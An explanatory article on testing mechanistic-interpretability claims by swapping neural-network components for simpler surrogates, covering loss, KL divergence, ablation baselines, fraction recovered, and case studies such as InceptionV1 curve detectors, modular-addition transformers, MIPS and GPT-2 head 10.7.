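# Replacing parts of a neural network with simpler stand-ins as a test of understanding

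## What a substitution test is and how it is scored

A trained neural network is a very large collection of numbers that nobody wrote and nobody can read as instructions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer such networks, make claims about what individual parts do. A substitution test checks such a claim by replacing the part with a simpler version that does only what the claim describes, then measuring how much the network's behavior changes. Any part that researchers can replace separately is a *component*, and the simpler version is a *surrogate*.

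If the network behaves the same with the surrogate in place, that is some evidence that the researchers understand the component, since a badly wrong description of an important component should disrupt the network's behavior. But networks also keep working after a swap for reasons unrelated to anyone's understanding, and the usual scores can make a poor surrogate look good.

### The parts of a transformer

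Most of the networks in this line of work are language models. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *N-gram Language Models*), or in practice to each possible next token, which may be a word or a piece of one. The standard design for large language models is the transformer. It turns each token of the text into a vector (a list of numbers), passes these vectors through a stack of blocks, often 12 to 96 of them, and converts the final vector at each position into probabilities for the next token (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Transformers*).

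Between the first step and the last, each position in the text has a *residual stream*, a running sum that starts as the token's own vector. Every component takes the current sum as input and adds its output back to the sum. This makes transformers convenient for substitution tests, because a researcher can replace one component's output with a different vector and let the rest of the network run.

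An *attention head* is a component that moves information between positions. Take a sentence about a chicken that didn't cross the road because it was too tired. To represent "it" properly, the model needs information from the position of "chicken", several tokens back. A head computes a query vector *q* from the current position *i*, and a key vector *k* and a value vector *v* from each position *j* up to and including the current one. Then:

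weight(i, j) = softmax over j of ( q_i · k_j / √d )

output(i) = ( sum over j of weight(i, j) × v_j ) × W

Here *d* is the dimension of the query and key vectors, softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and *W* is a learned matrix that maps the result back to the dimension of the residual stream. The table of weights is the head's *attention pattern*. It determines how much each position draws from each earlier one, while the value vectors and *W* determine what information the head moves between positions. A researcher can replace the whole head or only the pattern, but a surrogate for the pattern alone doesn't test claims about what information the head moves.

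The other main component is the *MLP layer*, which Jurafsky and Martin call the feedforward layer. It processes each position separately. It multiplies the incoming vector by one matrix, sets the negative results to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix. Newer models often replace the cutoff at zero with a smoother function. The numbers between the two multiplications are the layer's neurons. The original transformer had 2,048 neurons in each MLP layer and 512 numbers in its residual stream.

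### Measuring a change in behavior

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's behavior as the function from inputs to outputs that the model implements. Researchers can't compare two language models on every possible text, so they compare them on a sample and summarize the differences as a number.

The most common measure is the *cross-entropy loss*, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over all positions in the sample. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.05 gives a loss of about 3.0. *Perplexity* is the exponential of the loss, so a loss of 3.0 is a perplexity of about 20, which means the model is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Adding 0.1 to the loss multiplies the perplexity by about 1.105, whatever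 the starting loss. A perplexity increase of about 10% and a loss increase of 0.1 therefore indicate about the same amount of damage.

Loss depends only on the probability of the correct token, which means it can miss a good deal. Say the original model gives the correct token 0.5 and splits the rest 0.4 and 0.1 between two wrong ones. With the surrogate in place the correct token still gets 0.5, but the two wrong ones have traded shares. The loss hasn't moved. *KL divergence* picks up the difference, because it compares the two distributions token by token:

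KL(p, q) = sum over tokens x of p(x) × log( p(x) / q(x) )

Here *p* is the original model's distribution and *q* is the altered model's. The value is zero when the two are identical, and about 0.42 in the example. Averaging also hides differences, since a surrogate that lowers the loss on half the texts and raises it on the other half can leave the mean unchanged. *Copy Suppression* (2023), a detailed study of one attention head, explains that the change in loss measures how useful the head is to the model, while KL divergence measures how much the head affects the output, whether it helps or hurts.

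KL divergence isn't always the better choice, though, because some of what a component does may be noise, and a surrogate that leaves out the noise gets a worse KL score even if the predictions are just as accurate. Loss is the natural measure for a claim about why a model predicts well, while KL divergence is more suitable for a claim about everything a component does. Comparing only the model's top choice at each position is much cruder than either. *How far can observation take us*, a post on telling rival explanations of a network apart, points out that two models can agree on the most probable token everywhere and still have very different distributions.

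### Running the test

A substitution test starts with a component and a statement of what it does. The statement must be precise enough that it could be shown to be wrong and that someone could build from it, such as "this head puts all its weight on the previous token" rather than "this head deals with grammar." The researcher then builds a surrogate, which might be a formula, a rule, or a short program, that does only what the statement describes. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026), for instance, the components are attention heads and the surrogates are Python programs. A language model writes the programs from a summary of each head's attention patterns, and the researchers rank them by how well they predict the patterns on new text before putting them into the network.

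Next the researcher chooses inputs, runs both the original and altered networks on them, and compares the outputs. Everything outside the chosen component should stay unchanged. If the researcher retrained the rest of the network after the swap, it could adapt to a bad surrogate, and the researcher would learn little about the original component from a good score. The number of components replaced at once also matters. A single surrogate receives exactly the input that the original component received, but if the researcher replaces fifty components, the later surrogates receive inputs that the earlier ones have already distorted, and small errors can accumulate.

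The test inputs should be *held out*, meaning that nobody used them to build or select the surrogate. Jurafsky and Martin explain that a model that captures its training data perfectly but does terribly on everything else isn't much use. They add that researchers who test on the same held-out set many times will start tuning to it unintentionally. The inputs should also suit the claim being tested. A head that matters a great deal in sentences with repeated names may do almost nothing in ordinary web text, so a bad surrogate for it would still score well on average over web text. Testing only on sentences with repeated names would miss whatever else the head does.

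### Ablation and the fraction recovered

Suppose replacing a component with a surrogate raises the loss from 3.0 to 3.1. Whether that is a good result depends on how high the loss goes without the component. Researchers measure this by *ablation*, which means overwriting the component's output with something that carries no information about the current input. The three common ways to do this can give quite different results.

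Suppose that a component writes the number 6 into the residual stream when the subject of a sentence is plural and 4 when it is singular, and that later components use this number to choose between "are" and "is".

- *Zero ablation* writes 0. The later components have never received a 0 from this source, and they may malfunction in ways that have nothing to do with grammar.
- *Mean ablation* writes the component's average output, which is 5 if plural and singular subjects are equally common. This removes the information and keeps the component's usual level. Still, 5 is also a value that the component never produces.
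- *Resampling ablation* writes the component's output on another, randomly chosen input, so either 6 or 4. The value is always a normal one, but it's wrong about half the time, and the later components receive false information instead of none.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) makes the basic complaint about zero ablation, that zero is an arbitrary value to the model and there is no reason to expect it to be neutral. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) traces the harm through the residual stream. All components share it, so zeroing even an irrelevant one can push later, relevant components into conditions they never met in training. Mean ablation is much less likely to do this. Resampling avoids unnatural values for the component itself, and it also underlies causal scrubbing, a related test that needs no written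 surrogate. (All three remain ablations, and Geiger and colleagues note their common limit: an ablation can indicate whether a model uses a concept, but not how.)

The ablated loss gives the surrogate's loss a scale. The usual score is the *fraction recovered*:

fraction recovered = (ablated loss − surrogate loss) / (ablated loss − original loss)

A surrogate that does no better than deletion scores 0%, and one that fully restores the original loss scores 100%. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a typical procedure for one position in the network. The model is run three times: unchanged, with the activations at that position (the numbers the network computes there) set to zero, and with the substitute activations. The three losses then go into the formula.

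The surrogate in the earlier example gives a loss of 3.1 in a model whose original loss is 3.0. If zero ablation raises the loss to 3.5, the surrogate recovers (3.5 − 3.1) / (3.5 − 3.0), or 80%. If mean ablation raises the loss only to 3.2, the same surrogate recovers (3.2 − 3.1) / (3.2 − 3.0), or 50%. The two scores differ only because the researcher removed the component in a different way.

The formula is easier to see through in another form:

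fraction recovered = 1 − (surrogate loss − original loss) / (ablated loss − original loss)

The damage from the surrogate is 0.1 in both cases. A harsher ablation always gives the surrogate a higher score, because that damage is divided by a larger number. If some other ablation brought the loss to only 3.05, the same surrogate would score −100%, because the network would do better with the component ablated that way than with the surrogate in its place. Among ablations that replace the component's output with one fixed value, the strictest baseline is *optimal ablation*, which uses whatever constant gives the lowest loss. Zero and the mean are both constants, so neither can give a lower loss.

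Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, object to the zero baseline for surrogates that replace the entire residual stream at some layer. Zeroing the stream discards everything the network has computed up to that point, which makes the loss so large that even a very poor surrogate gets a high score. They prefer to measure how much training compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss as the altered one. The choice of ablation also matters for claims about circuits, the subsets of components said to carry out a task. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) warns that researchers who had ablated differently might have found a different circuit, and so a different account of the algorithm.

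One way to avoid this problem is to report the plain rise in loss, which *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls the splice cost. In the invented example it is 0.1, whichever ablation is used. But a splice cost of 0.1 could be excellent if deleting the component raises the loss by 2.0, and it is no better than deletion if deleting the component also raises the loss by 0.1. The most useful reports give all three losses and name the ablation, so that readers can calculate the other scores. Fraction recovered also works with KL divergence in place of loss. The original model's divergence from itself is zero, so the score becomes one minus the ratio of the surrogate's divergence to the ablated model's.

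### What a pass can mean

A surrogate passes if the loss hardly changes when it replaces the component. Researchers hope this means that the surrogate does the component's job and that their description of the job is right, at least for the inputs they tried. But the component may hardly have mattered, or the surrogate may work and still be as hard to understand as the component it replaced.

A deletion baseline addresses most of the worry that a surrogate will pass only because the component it replaces is unimportant. If the loss is 3.00 with the original component, 3.01 with the surrogate and 3.01 with the component deleted, the surrogate recovers nothing, even though it raises the loss by only 0.01. Judged by that increase alone, a constant or almost any other replacement would also have passed. But a small deletion effect doesn't prove that the component was doing nothing. Other components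 sometimes compensate for a missing one, and then deletion understates what it normally contributes.

A deletion baseline doesn't show whether a stand-in is easier to understand than the component it replaces, because an exact copy of the component also recovers 100%. Gao and colleagues describe a subtler case involving sparse autoencoders, trained layers that rewrite a network's activations using a few active units out of a very large set. Having fewer active units is supposed to make the result easier to interpret. Yet an infinitely wide autoencoder could give every possible activation its own unit, switch on only that unit each time, and reconstruct everything perfectly. It would score perfectly on accuracy and sparsity, but it would be a giant lookup table with no structure to learn from.

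The surrogate has to be something people can read, and some surrogates are easier to read than others. A one-sentence rule is easy to read. A thousand short programs may be hard to understand together, even if each one is easy. A trained layer with a million units, each needing its own explanation, leaves much of the explaining still to be done. A reasonable test is to ask someone who has studied the surrogate to predict what the component will do on a new input before running the network. If nobody can, the surrogate works as a replacement but does not yet explain the component.

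A readable surrogate with a high score may still be accurate only on the examples its makers looked at. For example, "this head attends to the previous token" and "this head attends to the most recent adjective" give the same answers on phrases like "red car" and "old house". Telling them apart requires other inputs, preferably ones chosen because the two descriptions disagree on them. Random held-out text protects well against memorization, but less well against a description that fails only in rare cases, since random text seldom contains them.

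### Same output, different mechanism

Even perfect agreement leaves something open. Computer scientists have long distinguished a function, which says what output goes with each input, from an algorithm that computes it. *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* uses two standard sorting methods, quicksort and mergesort, as an example of different algorithms for the same function. Here are two simpler ones:

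- Program A: go through the list and swap any neighbors that are out of order; repeat until a pass makes no swaps.
- Program B: find the smallest item in the unsorted part and swap it to the front of that part; repeat until everything is in place.

Given the list 3, 2, 1, programs A and B both return 1, 2, 3, but after one round A holds 2, 1, 3 and B already holds 1, 2, 3. Comparing final outputs can't distinguish the programs on lists of plain numbers, but it can when they sort people by age and two people are the same age. If the list is Ann (40), Bob (40), Cy (30), program A returns Cy, Ann, Bob, and program B returns Cy, Bob, Ann. Someone who had tested only lists without ties would have found perfect agreement and wrongly expected the programs to agree on this list too.

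*Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity* (2025) calls agreement on outputs the weakest form of equivalence between algorithms, because infinitely many algorithms match any given algorithm on a finite set of inputs. Every substitution test uses a finite set of inputs. Geiger and colleagues make a related point about LIME, a method that explains a model's prediction by fitting a simple model to its behavior on similar inputs. LIME gives the same explanation for any two models that behave identically, even if their internal steps differ, so it can't show what those steps are.

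Replacing one component is more demanding than imitating a whole network, because the rest of the network has to be able to use the surrogate's output. Olah (2025) makes this argument in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* for transcoders, which are sparse layers trained to compute an MLP layer's output from its input. Each transcoder has to reproduce the network's true intermediate state after a single step, which greatly limits how much its mechanism can differ from the original. Similarly, two sorting programs that had to match each other's memory after every step would probably have to be the same program. Olah treats this constraint as limiting the problem without eliminating it, since a transcoder can still compute the right output by a different mechanism.

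How much this matters depends on what the researchers claimed. If they claimed only that a head copies information from the previous token, it doesn't matter how the head's weights do this, so a surrogate that copies by some other means is a fair test. If they claimed that an MLP layer adds two numbers by a particular method, a surrogate that adds them correctly supports the claim that the layer adds, but doesn't test whether it uses that method. To test that, they would have to replace the pieces inside the layer that are supposed to carry out the method.

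## Curve detectors and modular addition rebuilt by hand

The most demanding way to make a surrogate is to set every number in it by hand. If a hand-set surrogate works, its makers' description was complete enough to build from, because the surrogate contains only what they put there. A trained surrogate may work for reasons they never learn. Researchers have set the numbers by hand, or come close to it, for a group of curve-detecting neurons in an image network and for a small transformer that does modular addition.

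### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

InceptionV1 is an image classifier, a network that takes a picture and outputs a probability for each of many labels. It has no attention heads or residual stream. Each neuron applies one small grid of weights at every position in the image, so it responds to the same shape wherever the shape appears. Ten of the network's neurons respond to curves, each at a different orientation. *Curve Detectors* studies these neurons' behavior, partly because artificial curves are simple to generate.

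In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) traced how the weights produce these responses. The first layer contains Gabor filters, which respond to an edge or stripe at a particular angle. Later neurons combine Gabor filters into line detectors, and neurons after those combine lines and slightly bent "early curves" into full curves. Each curve detector has positive weights on the line detectors that match the curve's tangent at each position. For example, a neuron that responds to an arch has positive weights on detectors for rising lines on the left, level lines in the middle and falling lines on the right.

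The other curve neurons use roughly the same arrangement, rotated to another angle, and so do many of the line detectors beneath them. The circuit has around 50,000 weights, but this symmetry cuts the amount of explaining by a factor of about 50, because anyone who understands one neuron in a family can get the others by rotation.

It also means that a few rules can generate all the weights. Olah's 2020 slides, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, describe a "clean room" reimplementation of hundreds of neurons over five layers. In software, the term means rewriting a program from a description of what it does, without looking at the original code. A small Python program filled in the weights, with no training and no copying from InceptionV1.

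Cammarata and colleagues tested both the learned and the hand-set neurons on synthetic curves and measured how strongly each neuron activated. The hand-set neurons approximated the learned ones across a range of radii and orientations, but handled color and texture much less well. The rules evidently capture how the network detects a curved outline, though not what makes that detection robust in real photographs.

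This comparison leaves out the rest of InceptionV1, so it isn't yet a substitution test. Later layers use the curve neurons' output on photographs, most of which contain few clean curves. A hand-set neuron that fired too strongly on fur or brickwork could match the original on synthetic curves and still make the network worse at recognizing dogs.

*200 COP in MI*, a list of open research problems by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, reports that the researchers who hand-coded the neurons also inserted them into the network and "(mostly)" recovered its original performance. The list gives no loss, accuracy or ablation baseline, so the fraction recovered can't be calculated, and Nanda warns that image models are outside his expertise. He also includes how much of the original performance hand-coded curve detectors can recover as an open problem. The curve work is good evidence about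 how these neurons respond to curves, but much weaker evidence that the rest of the network could work without the originals.

### Addition on a circle

Nanda also led a study with much better numbers, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons to add modulo 113. The network receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and must output the remainder when their sum is divided by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The network first memorized the training pairs and failed on the others. It took about 10,000 passes through the training data to get nearly all of the others right. This delayed generalization is called *grokking*.

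The network adds by turning numbers into angles. For some whole number k, called the frequency, it represents the number a by the cosine and sine of the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. That places a on a circle. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding two angles, and the school identities for doing so are:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

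The attention heads and the MLP layer compute these between them. The network must then give a score to every candidate answer c, and a third identity supplies it:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

For any given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so the final matrix can hold them as ordinary weights. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when w(a + b − c) is a whole number of turns, which requires k(a + b − c) to be a multiple of 113. Since 113 is prime and k is smaller than 113, a + b − c must be a multiple of 113. The only candidate from 0 to 112 that satisfies this is the right answer.

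Take 100 + 50 at frequency 14, where each step of one number turns the angle by about 44.6 degrees. After dropping full turns, 100 lands at 140.2 degrees and 50 at 70.1 degrees. Their cosines are −0.768 and 0.341, and their sines are 0.640 and 0.940. The identities give:

cosine of the sum = (−0.768 × 0.341) − (0.640 × 0.940) = −0.864

sine of the sum = (0.640 × 0.341) + (−0.768 × 0.940) = −0.504

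This is the point at 210.3 degrees, exactly where 37 sits, so 37 scores 1. But 45 sits only 3.2 degrees away and scores 0.998, which is too close to 1 to separate the two reliably. To widen the gap, the network adds up the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). With equal weights, 37 scores 5 and 45 scores about 1.4, mostly because at frequency 35 the two numbers are almost on opposite sides of the circle.

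### What happened to the loss

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by changing the network in several places, one change at a time.

| Change | Loss afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with fitted formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) terms in each neuron | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the final scores | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
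| Replace the final scores with the sum of five cosines | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP layer that carry the key frequencies | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten directions and keep everything else | 5.27 |

The sum of five cosines is the closest thing here to a stand-in for the whole network. It has one fitted coefficient for each frequency and explains 95% of the variance in the network's raw scores. Five coefficients are too few to overfit 1.4 million scores.

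Most of the replacements lowered the loss, which suggests that the remaining 5% of the variance was noise that slightly hurt the network's performance. So the formula explains why the network adds correctly, but not everything the network does.

Replacing the 433 neurons raised the loss by 3%, and keeping only the trigonometric terms in each neuron lowered it by 77%. Both changes are tiny in absolute terms, because the unmodified network already gives the right answer a probability of more than 0.999999 on a typical pair. Removing the ten directions, shown in the last row of the table, raises the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability. Measured against that ablation, every surrogate in the table recovers 100% to many decimal places, so the fraction recovered is no use for ranking them.

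Each of the 433 formulas is a quadratic in the sines and cosines of a single frequency, fitted to a neuron's output for each pair of numbers. Each formula accounts for over 85% of the variance in its neuron's output, but it doesn't explain how the neuron's weights and its cutoff at zero produce that output. The 79 neurons that didn't fit this pattern stayed as they were.

Nanda and colleagues also used the account to track how the network learned. They measured the loss at earlier stages of training with only the five key frequencies in place. This loss began falling long before performance on the test pairs improved, so the circular method was taking shape during that flat period. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, calls grokking the setting where researchers have most completely demonstrated this kind of measurement.

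### The same sums by another method

Other networks do modular addition correctly by a different method. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers to add modulo 59 and varied how much freedom the attention heads had. They call the method described above the Clock. It requires multiplying a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b, which attention can do because attention weights depend on the input and multiply the value vectors. In some networks, however, they fixed the attention weights to a constant, so attention could only average the two points on the circle.

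The average is enough to determine the sum. On an ordinary clock face, 1 + 3, 12 + 4 and 7 + 9 all come to 4. The midpoint between 1 and 3 lies toward 2, as does the midpoint between 12 and 4, while the midpoint between 7 and 9 lies toward 8, directly opposite. All three midpoints are on the line through 2 and 8. Each possible sum has its own line, so the network can find the answer by identifying which line the midpoint is on. The regions around these lines look like pizza slices, so Zhong and colleagues named the method the Pizza.

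It has a weakness that the Clock doesn't share. The midpoint between 1 and 7 is the center of the circle, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. When two numbers lie opposite each other, the midpoint contains no information about their sum. An extra factor in the Pizza's scores reflects this:

Clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

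The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the center. It shrinks to zero as a and b approach opposite sides.

Zhong and colleagues looked for this factor by reducing the constant-attention network to one circle at a time. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores, against about 75% for the Clock formula. With a single circle left, the network got only 32.8% of the sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between a and b, as the Pizza method implies. The network with ordinary attention showed no such dependence on the difference. Both networks got every sum right when intact.

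If someone replaced the constant-attention network with a Clock formula, the matching answers would hide the difference in method, as with the two sorting programs. The Clock account of Nanda's own network still holds, because that network had ordinary attention and the evidence included its neurons and weights as well as its answers. But the account doesn't automatically apply to other networks trained on the same task. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained, and around 10% of those with two to four layers, placed the numbers on clean circles. The rest used arrangements such as lines and three-dimensional curves, and the researchers left the methods behind them for later work. Nanda and colleagues had found that the networks they trained were broadly alike, so the mix of methods probably depends a good deal on the training setup.

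### Inside the MLP layer

Both studies established the MLP layer's inputs and outputs, but neither explained how the neurons compute the outputs from the inputs. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) examined this computation in constant-attention networks adding modulo 59. In these networks, the MLP layer receives the midpoint, which lies at half the angle w(a + b) or in the opposite direction, and must produce the cosine and sine of the full angle. In effect, it has to double the angle using only weighted sums and a cutoff at zero.

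It does so by adding up areas. Each neuron has its own phase φ, a fixed offset added to the incoming angle. The neuron cuts off the negative part of the resulting cosine, and its output weight for candidate c is another cosine with twice the offset. If there were infinitely many neurons, with phases spread evenly around the circle, their sum would be an integral with a known value:

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w(a + b − c))

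ReLU is the cutoff at zero, and the integral runs from −π to π. The right-hand side is the score the network needs. A real network has 512 neurons shared among a few frequencies, so each neuron acts as one rectangle in the sort of sum students use to estimate the area under a curve. (A further factor for the midpoint's distance from the center multiplies the whole thing.)

Yip and colleagues calculated how far the neurons' actual sum was from the integral, rather than putting the integral into the network as a surrogate. In their main network, the gap was 3% to 5%, depending on the frequency. They also proved an upper limit on the gap for every input without running the inputs, but the limit was loose, at 48% to 70%. They attribute the looseness to not fully understanding how errors in neighboring rectangles cancel. In 100 of the 151 networks they trained, every neuron had the matching input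 and output frequencies that the account requires.

Their most instructive result is that the Clock formula fits the main network's final scores better than the Pizza formula does, explaining 98% of the variance against 86%, even though the network can't use the Clock method because its attention is constant. This happens because the simple Pizza account omits a correction. Most neurons also respond weakly to a second frequency, twice their main one. This second response favors the right answer when the two numbers are nearly opposite, where the main response fades, so the total looks like the output of a Clock. Zhong and colleagues had seen the opposite ranking because they looked at one circle at a time, which probably removed the correction.

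So the formula that best predicted the scores described a method the network wasn't using. Discovering this required examining the individual neurons. Neither a high score nor a comparison between two candidate formulas would have revealed it.

### Code from recurrent networks

All of this took a lot of manual work for one kind of sum. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) automated the job for recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry a vector called the hidden state from each step to the next. Their system, MIPS, searches for the smallest network that performs a task perfectly, then simplifies its weights without changing its behavior. Next it checks whether the hidden states fall into separate clusters or onto a regular grid. If they do, it labels each state with bits or whole numbers, turning the network into a lookup table that gives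 the next state for each combination of state and input. Finally, it searches for short formulas that reproduce the table and writes them out in Python.

For adding two binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, one for each combination of the answer's current digit and the carry. The resulting program adds in columns, as children learn to do, but in binary. The carry becomes 1 whenever at least two of the three incoming bits are 1.

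MIPS produced a fully accurate program for 32 of 62 tasks, or 52%. Michaud and colleagues had excluded from the 62 any task on which training fell short of 100% accuracy. The failures had two main causes. Sometimes the hidden states were too noisy, and a few wrong entries in the table kept the search from finding a formula. In other cases, such as finding the most common number in a list, the network tracked a continuous quantity, so there were no separate states to label. MIPS succeeded on the task of keeping a running total modulo 3 but failed on the versions with modulo 4 through 8.

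The simplification step affects whether anyone can read the result. To add the last five numbers in a list, MIPS without simplification gave a program that is close to useless as a description of the task. It is full of constants such as 198, 472 and 483, and its five variables feed into one another. With simplification, the program stores the last five numbers and adds them up.

A program of this kind replaces the entire network, so no remaining part has to use its output. The program is connected to the network by how MIPS derived it. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model, wrote fully accurate programs for 30 of the same tasks from examples of inputs and outputs. Those programs pass the same accuracy test, but they are no evidence about how the networks work, because GPT-4 Turbo was not given the networks.

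### Why these tasks suit rewriting

Arithmetic on small numbers removes two of the usual difficulties. First, researchers can list every input, all 12,769 pairs for addition modulo 113, so the test set leaves out no rare cases. For a recurrent network with a handful of discrete states, the lookup table similarly covers lists of any length. Second, the mathematics was already known, so Nanda and colleagues could recognize the centuries-old angle identities in the weights.

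Neither advantage settles which method a network uses. Yip and colleagues point out that running the MLP layer on every input gives no understanding of how it works internally, even though the resulting table is complete. Knowing the mathematics can also make a familiar formula look like the whole answer. For example, the Clock formula has a 98% fit to a Pizza network, which uses a different method.

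The curve detectors had the advantage of familiar mathematics, the geometry of lines and tangents, but nobody can list every photograph they might be given. The hand-set neurons handled the colors and textures of photographs badly.

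## One GPT-2 attention head reduced to a single rule

As with photographs, nobody can list every possible input when the input is ordinary text. One of the most thorough attempts to explain a component on such text is of a single attention head in GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The model has 12 layers of 12 heads, and researchers call this head 10.7 because it is number 7 in layer 10, counting from zero. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall and colleagues claim that the head's main role is to lower the probability of a word that earlier layers predict and that already appears in the text.

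One example is "All's fair in love and war". When the model reaches "and", the earlier layers predict "love" again, because a word that has appeared once is more likely to appear again. Head 10.7 attends to the first "love" and writes a vector into the residual stream that makes a second "love" less likely. This leaves more probability for "war".

Earlier researchers studying narrow tasks had found similar heads that consistently made the correct answer less likely. Copy suppression explains this behavior because the correct answer in those tasks happened to be a word from the prompt.

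### Evidence from text and weights

McDougall and colleagues first looked at the positions in web text where removing the head hurt the model's predictions most. The top 5% of positions accounted for half of the head's reduction in loss, and 80% of a sample from them fitted the description. For instance, after "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", the earlier layers predict another "Adobe", but the next word is "passwords".

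They then examined the head's weights. GPT-2 has a fixed vector, the *output direction*, for each token in its vocabulary. A token's *logit*, the raw score that softmax turns into a probability, is the dot product of the final residual stream with that token's output direction. A component can therefore make "love" less likely by adding a negative multiple of the output direction for "love" to the residual stream.

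For each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, the researchers calculated how the head would change the logits if it attended to that token alone. In 84.7% of cases, the token itself was among the ten whose logits fell the most. Many of the exceptions were words like "of" and "the", which are rarely useful to copy. To test attention, they fed the head a residual stream that contained only the prediction of one token. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, the head attended to that token more than to any other.

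### Restricting the head to the rule

To test how much of the head's behavior on real text the rule explains, the researchers kept only the part of its output that the rule describes. A head's output at any position is a sum of vectors, one for each token it can attend to (the *source tokens*), each multiplied by its attention weight. They restricted this sum in two ways.

1. The output restriction keeps only the part of each vector that lies along the source token's own output direction, and only if that part is negative. If c is the vector and u is the output direction scaled to length one, then c becomes min(0, c · u) × u. This reduces 768 numbers to a single one, the amount by which the head pushes that token down.
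2. The attention restriction ranks the source tokens by how strongly the residual stream entering the head already predicts each of them as the next token. The top 5% keep their vectors. The researchers mean-ablated the rest.

At "and" in the example, "love" is strongly predicted, so its vector passes the second restriction. The first restriction then keeps only the part of that vector that lowers the prediction of "love". The vectors from words such as "fair" and "in" are replaced by averages, which carry no information about this sentence.

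The researchers ran the restricted head on OpenWebText, a public re-creation of GPT-2's training text, and measured the KL divergence from the original model's predictions. They set the zero point by mean-ablating the head's *direct effect*, the effect of its output on the final logits without passing through later components. Their score, called the effect explained, is the KL version of the fraction recovered, or one minus the ratio of the restricted head's divergence to the ablated head's.

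| What the researchers restricted | Effect explained |
|---|---|
| Output and attention | 76.9% |
| Output only | 81.1% |
| Attention only | 95.2% |
| Output and attention, on the 1% of positions where mean ablation changes the predictions most | 88.1% |

Most of the shortfall comes from the output restriction, which causes a loss of about 19 points on its own, compared with about 5 for the attention restriction. One likely reason is that the head also suppresses words closely related to the one it attends to. In 42% of the cases examined, the source token was among the ten most suppressed tokens but was not the most suppressed. The most suppressed token in these cases was usually a variant of the source, such as "prison" when the source was "prisons". The output restriction keeps only the direction for the exact token, so it discards some of the suppression of related words.

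### What the 76.9% leaves out

The score depends heavily on the measure. Mean-ablating the head's direct effect raises the average loss by only about 0.01, from about 3.03. The restricted head recovers 82% of that increase, leaving the loss roughly 0.002 higher than with the full head. But head 10.7 worsens predictions almost as often as it improves them, and these changes largely cancel in the average. When McDougall and colleagues measured the size of the change in loss at each position, ignoring its sign, the restricted head recovered only 45%. The rule therefore accounts for the head's average benefit much better than it reproduces the head's effect on each prediction.

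The same restrictions preserve more than 50% of the effect of many other heads in the last three layers, including heads that don't specialize in suppression. Head 10.7 scores higher than all of them, but its 76.9% looks less impressive given how high their scores are.

The test also left the head's own attention weights in place. The restricted version pushes "love" down hard if the head puts 60% of its attention there, and only slightly if it puts 2%. The original query and key calculations still set those percentages, and the rule doesn't predict them. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that they don't explain precisely when suppression occurs or how strong it will be. So 76.9% is the score of a restricted version of the original head, not of an independent rewrite, which would have to compute the attention weights too.

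A separate experiment left the head's output alone but replaced its attention to each source token with a value calculated only from how strongly the residual stream pointed along that token's output direction. This recovered 25% of the effect. Adding related words, along with a learned scale and offset for every token in the vocabulary, raised the figure to 61%, but that version has around 100,000 fitted numbers, so it is hardly a single rule.

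In most of the stand-in's worst failures, the original head was attending mainly to a capitalized word. The researchers think these failures occur because their calculation misses some cases of copy suppression, not because the head has a second function. Some of the information that guides the head's attention lies outside the output directions, and they couldn't identify it.

### Self-repair

Researchers use the term *self-repair* for the way later components make up for part of the damage when an earlier one is deleted.

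In one well-studied task, GPT-2 Small has to finish a sentence like "John and Mary went out, and Mary gave a drink to" with "John". Three heads do much of the copying of the right name to the output. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that deleting all three reduced the right name's 2.57-logit lead over the wrong one by only 0.28 logits. Deleting them along with eight backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

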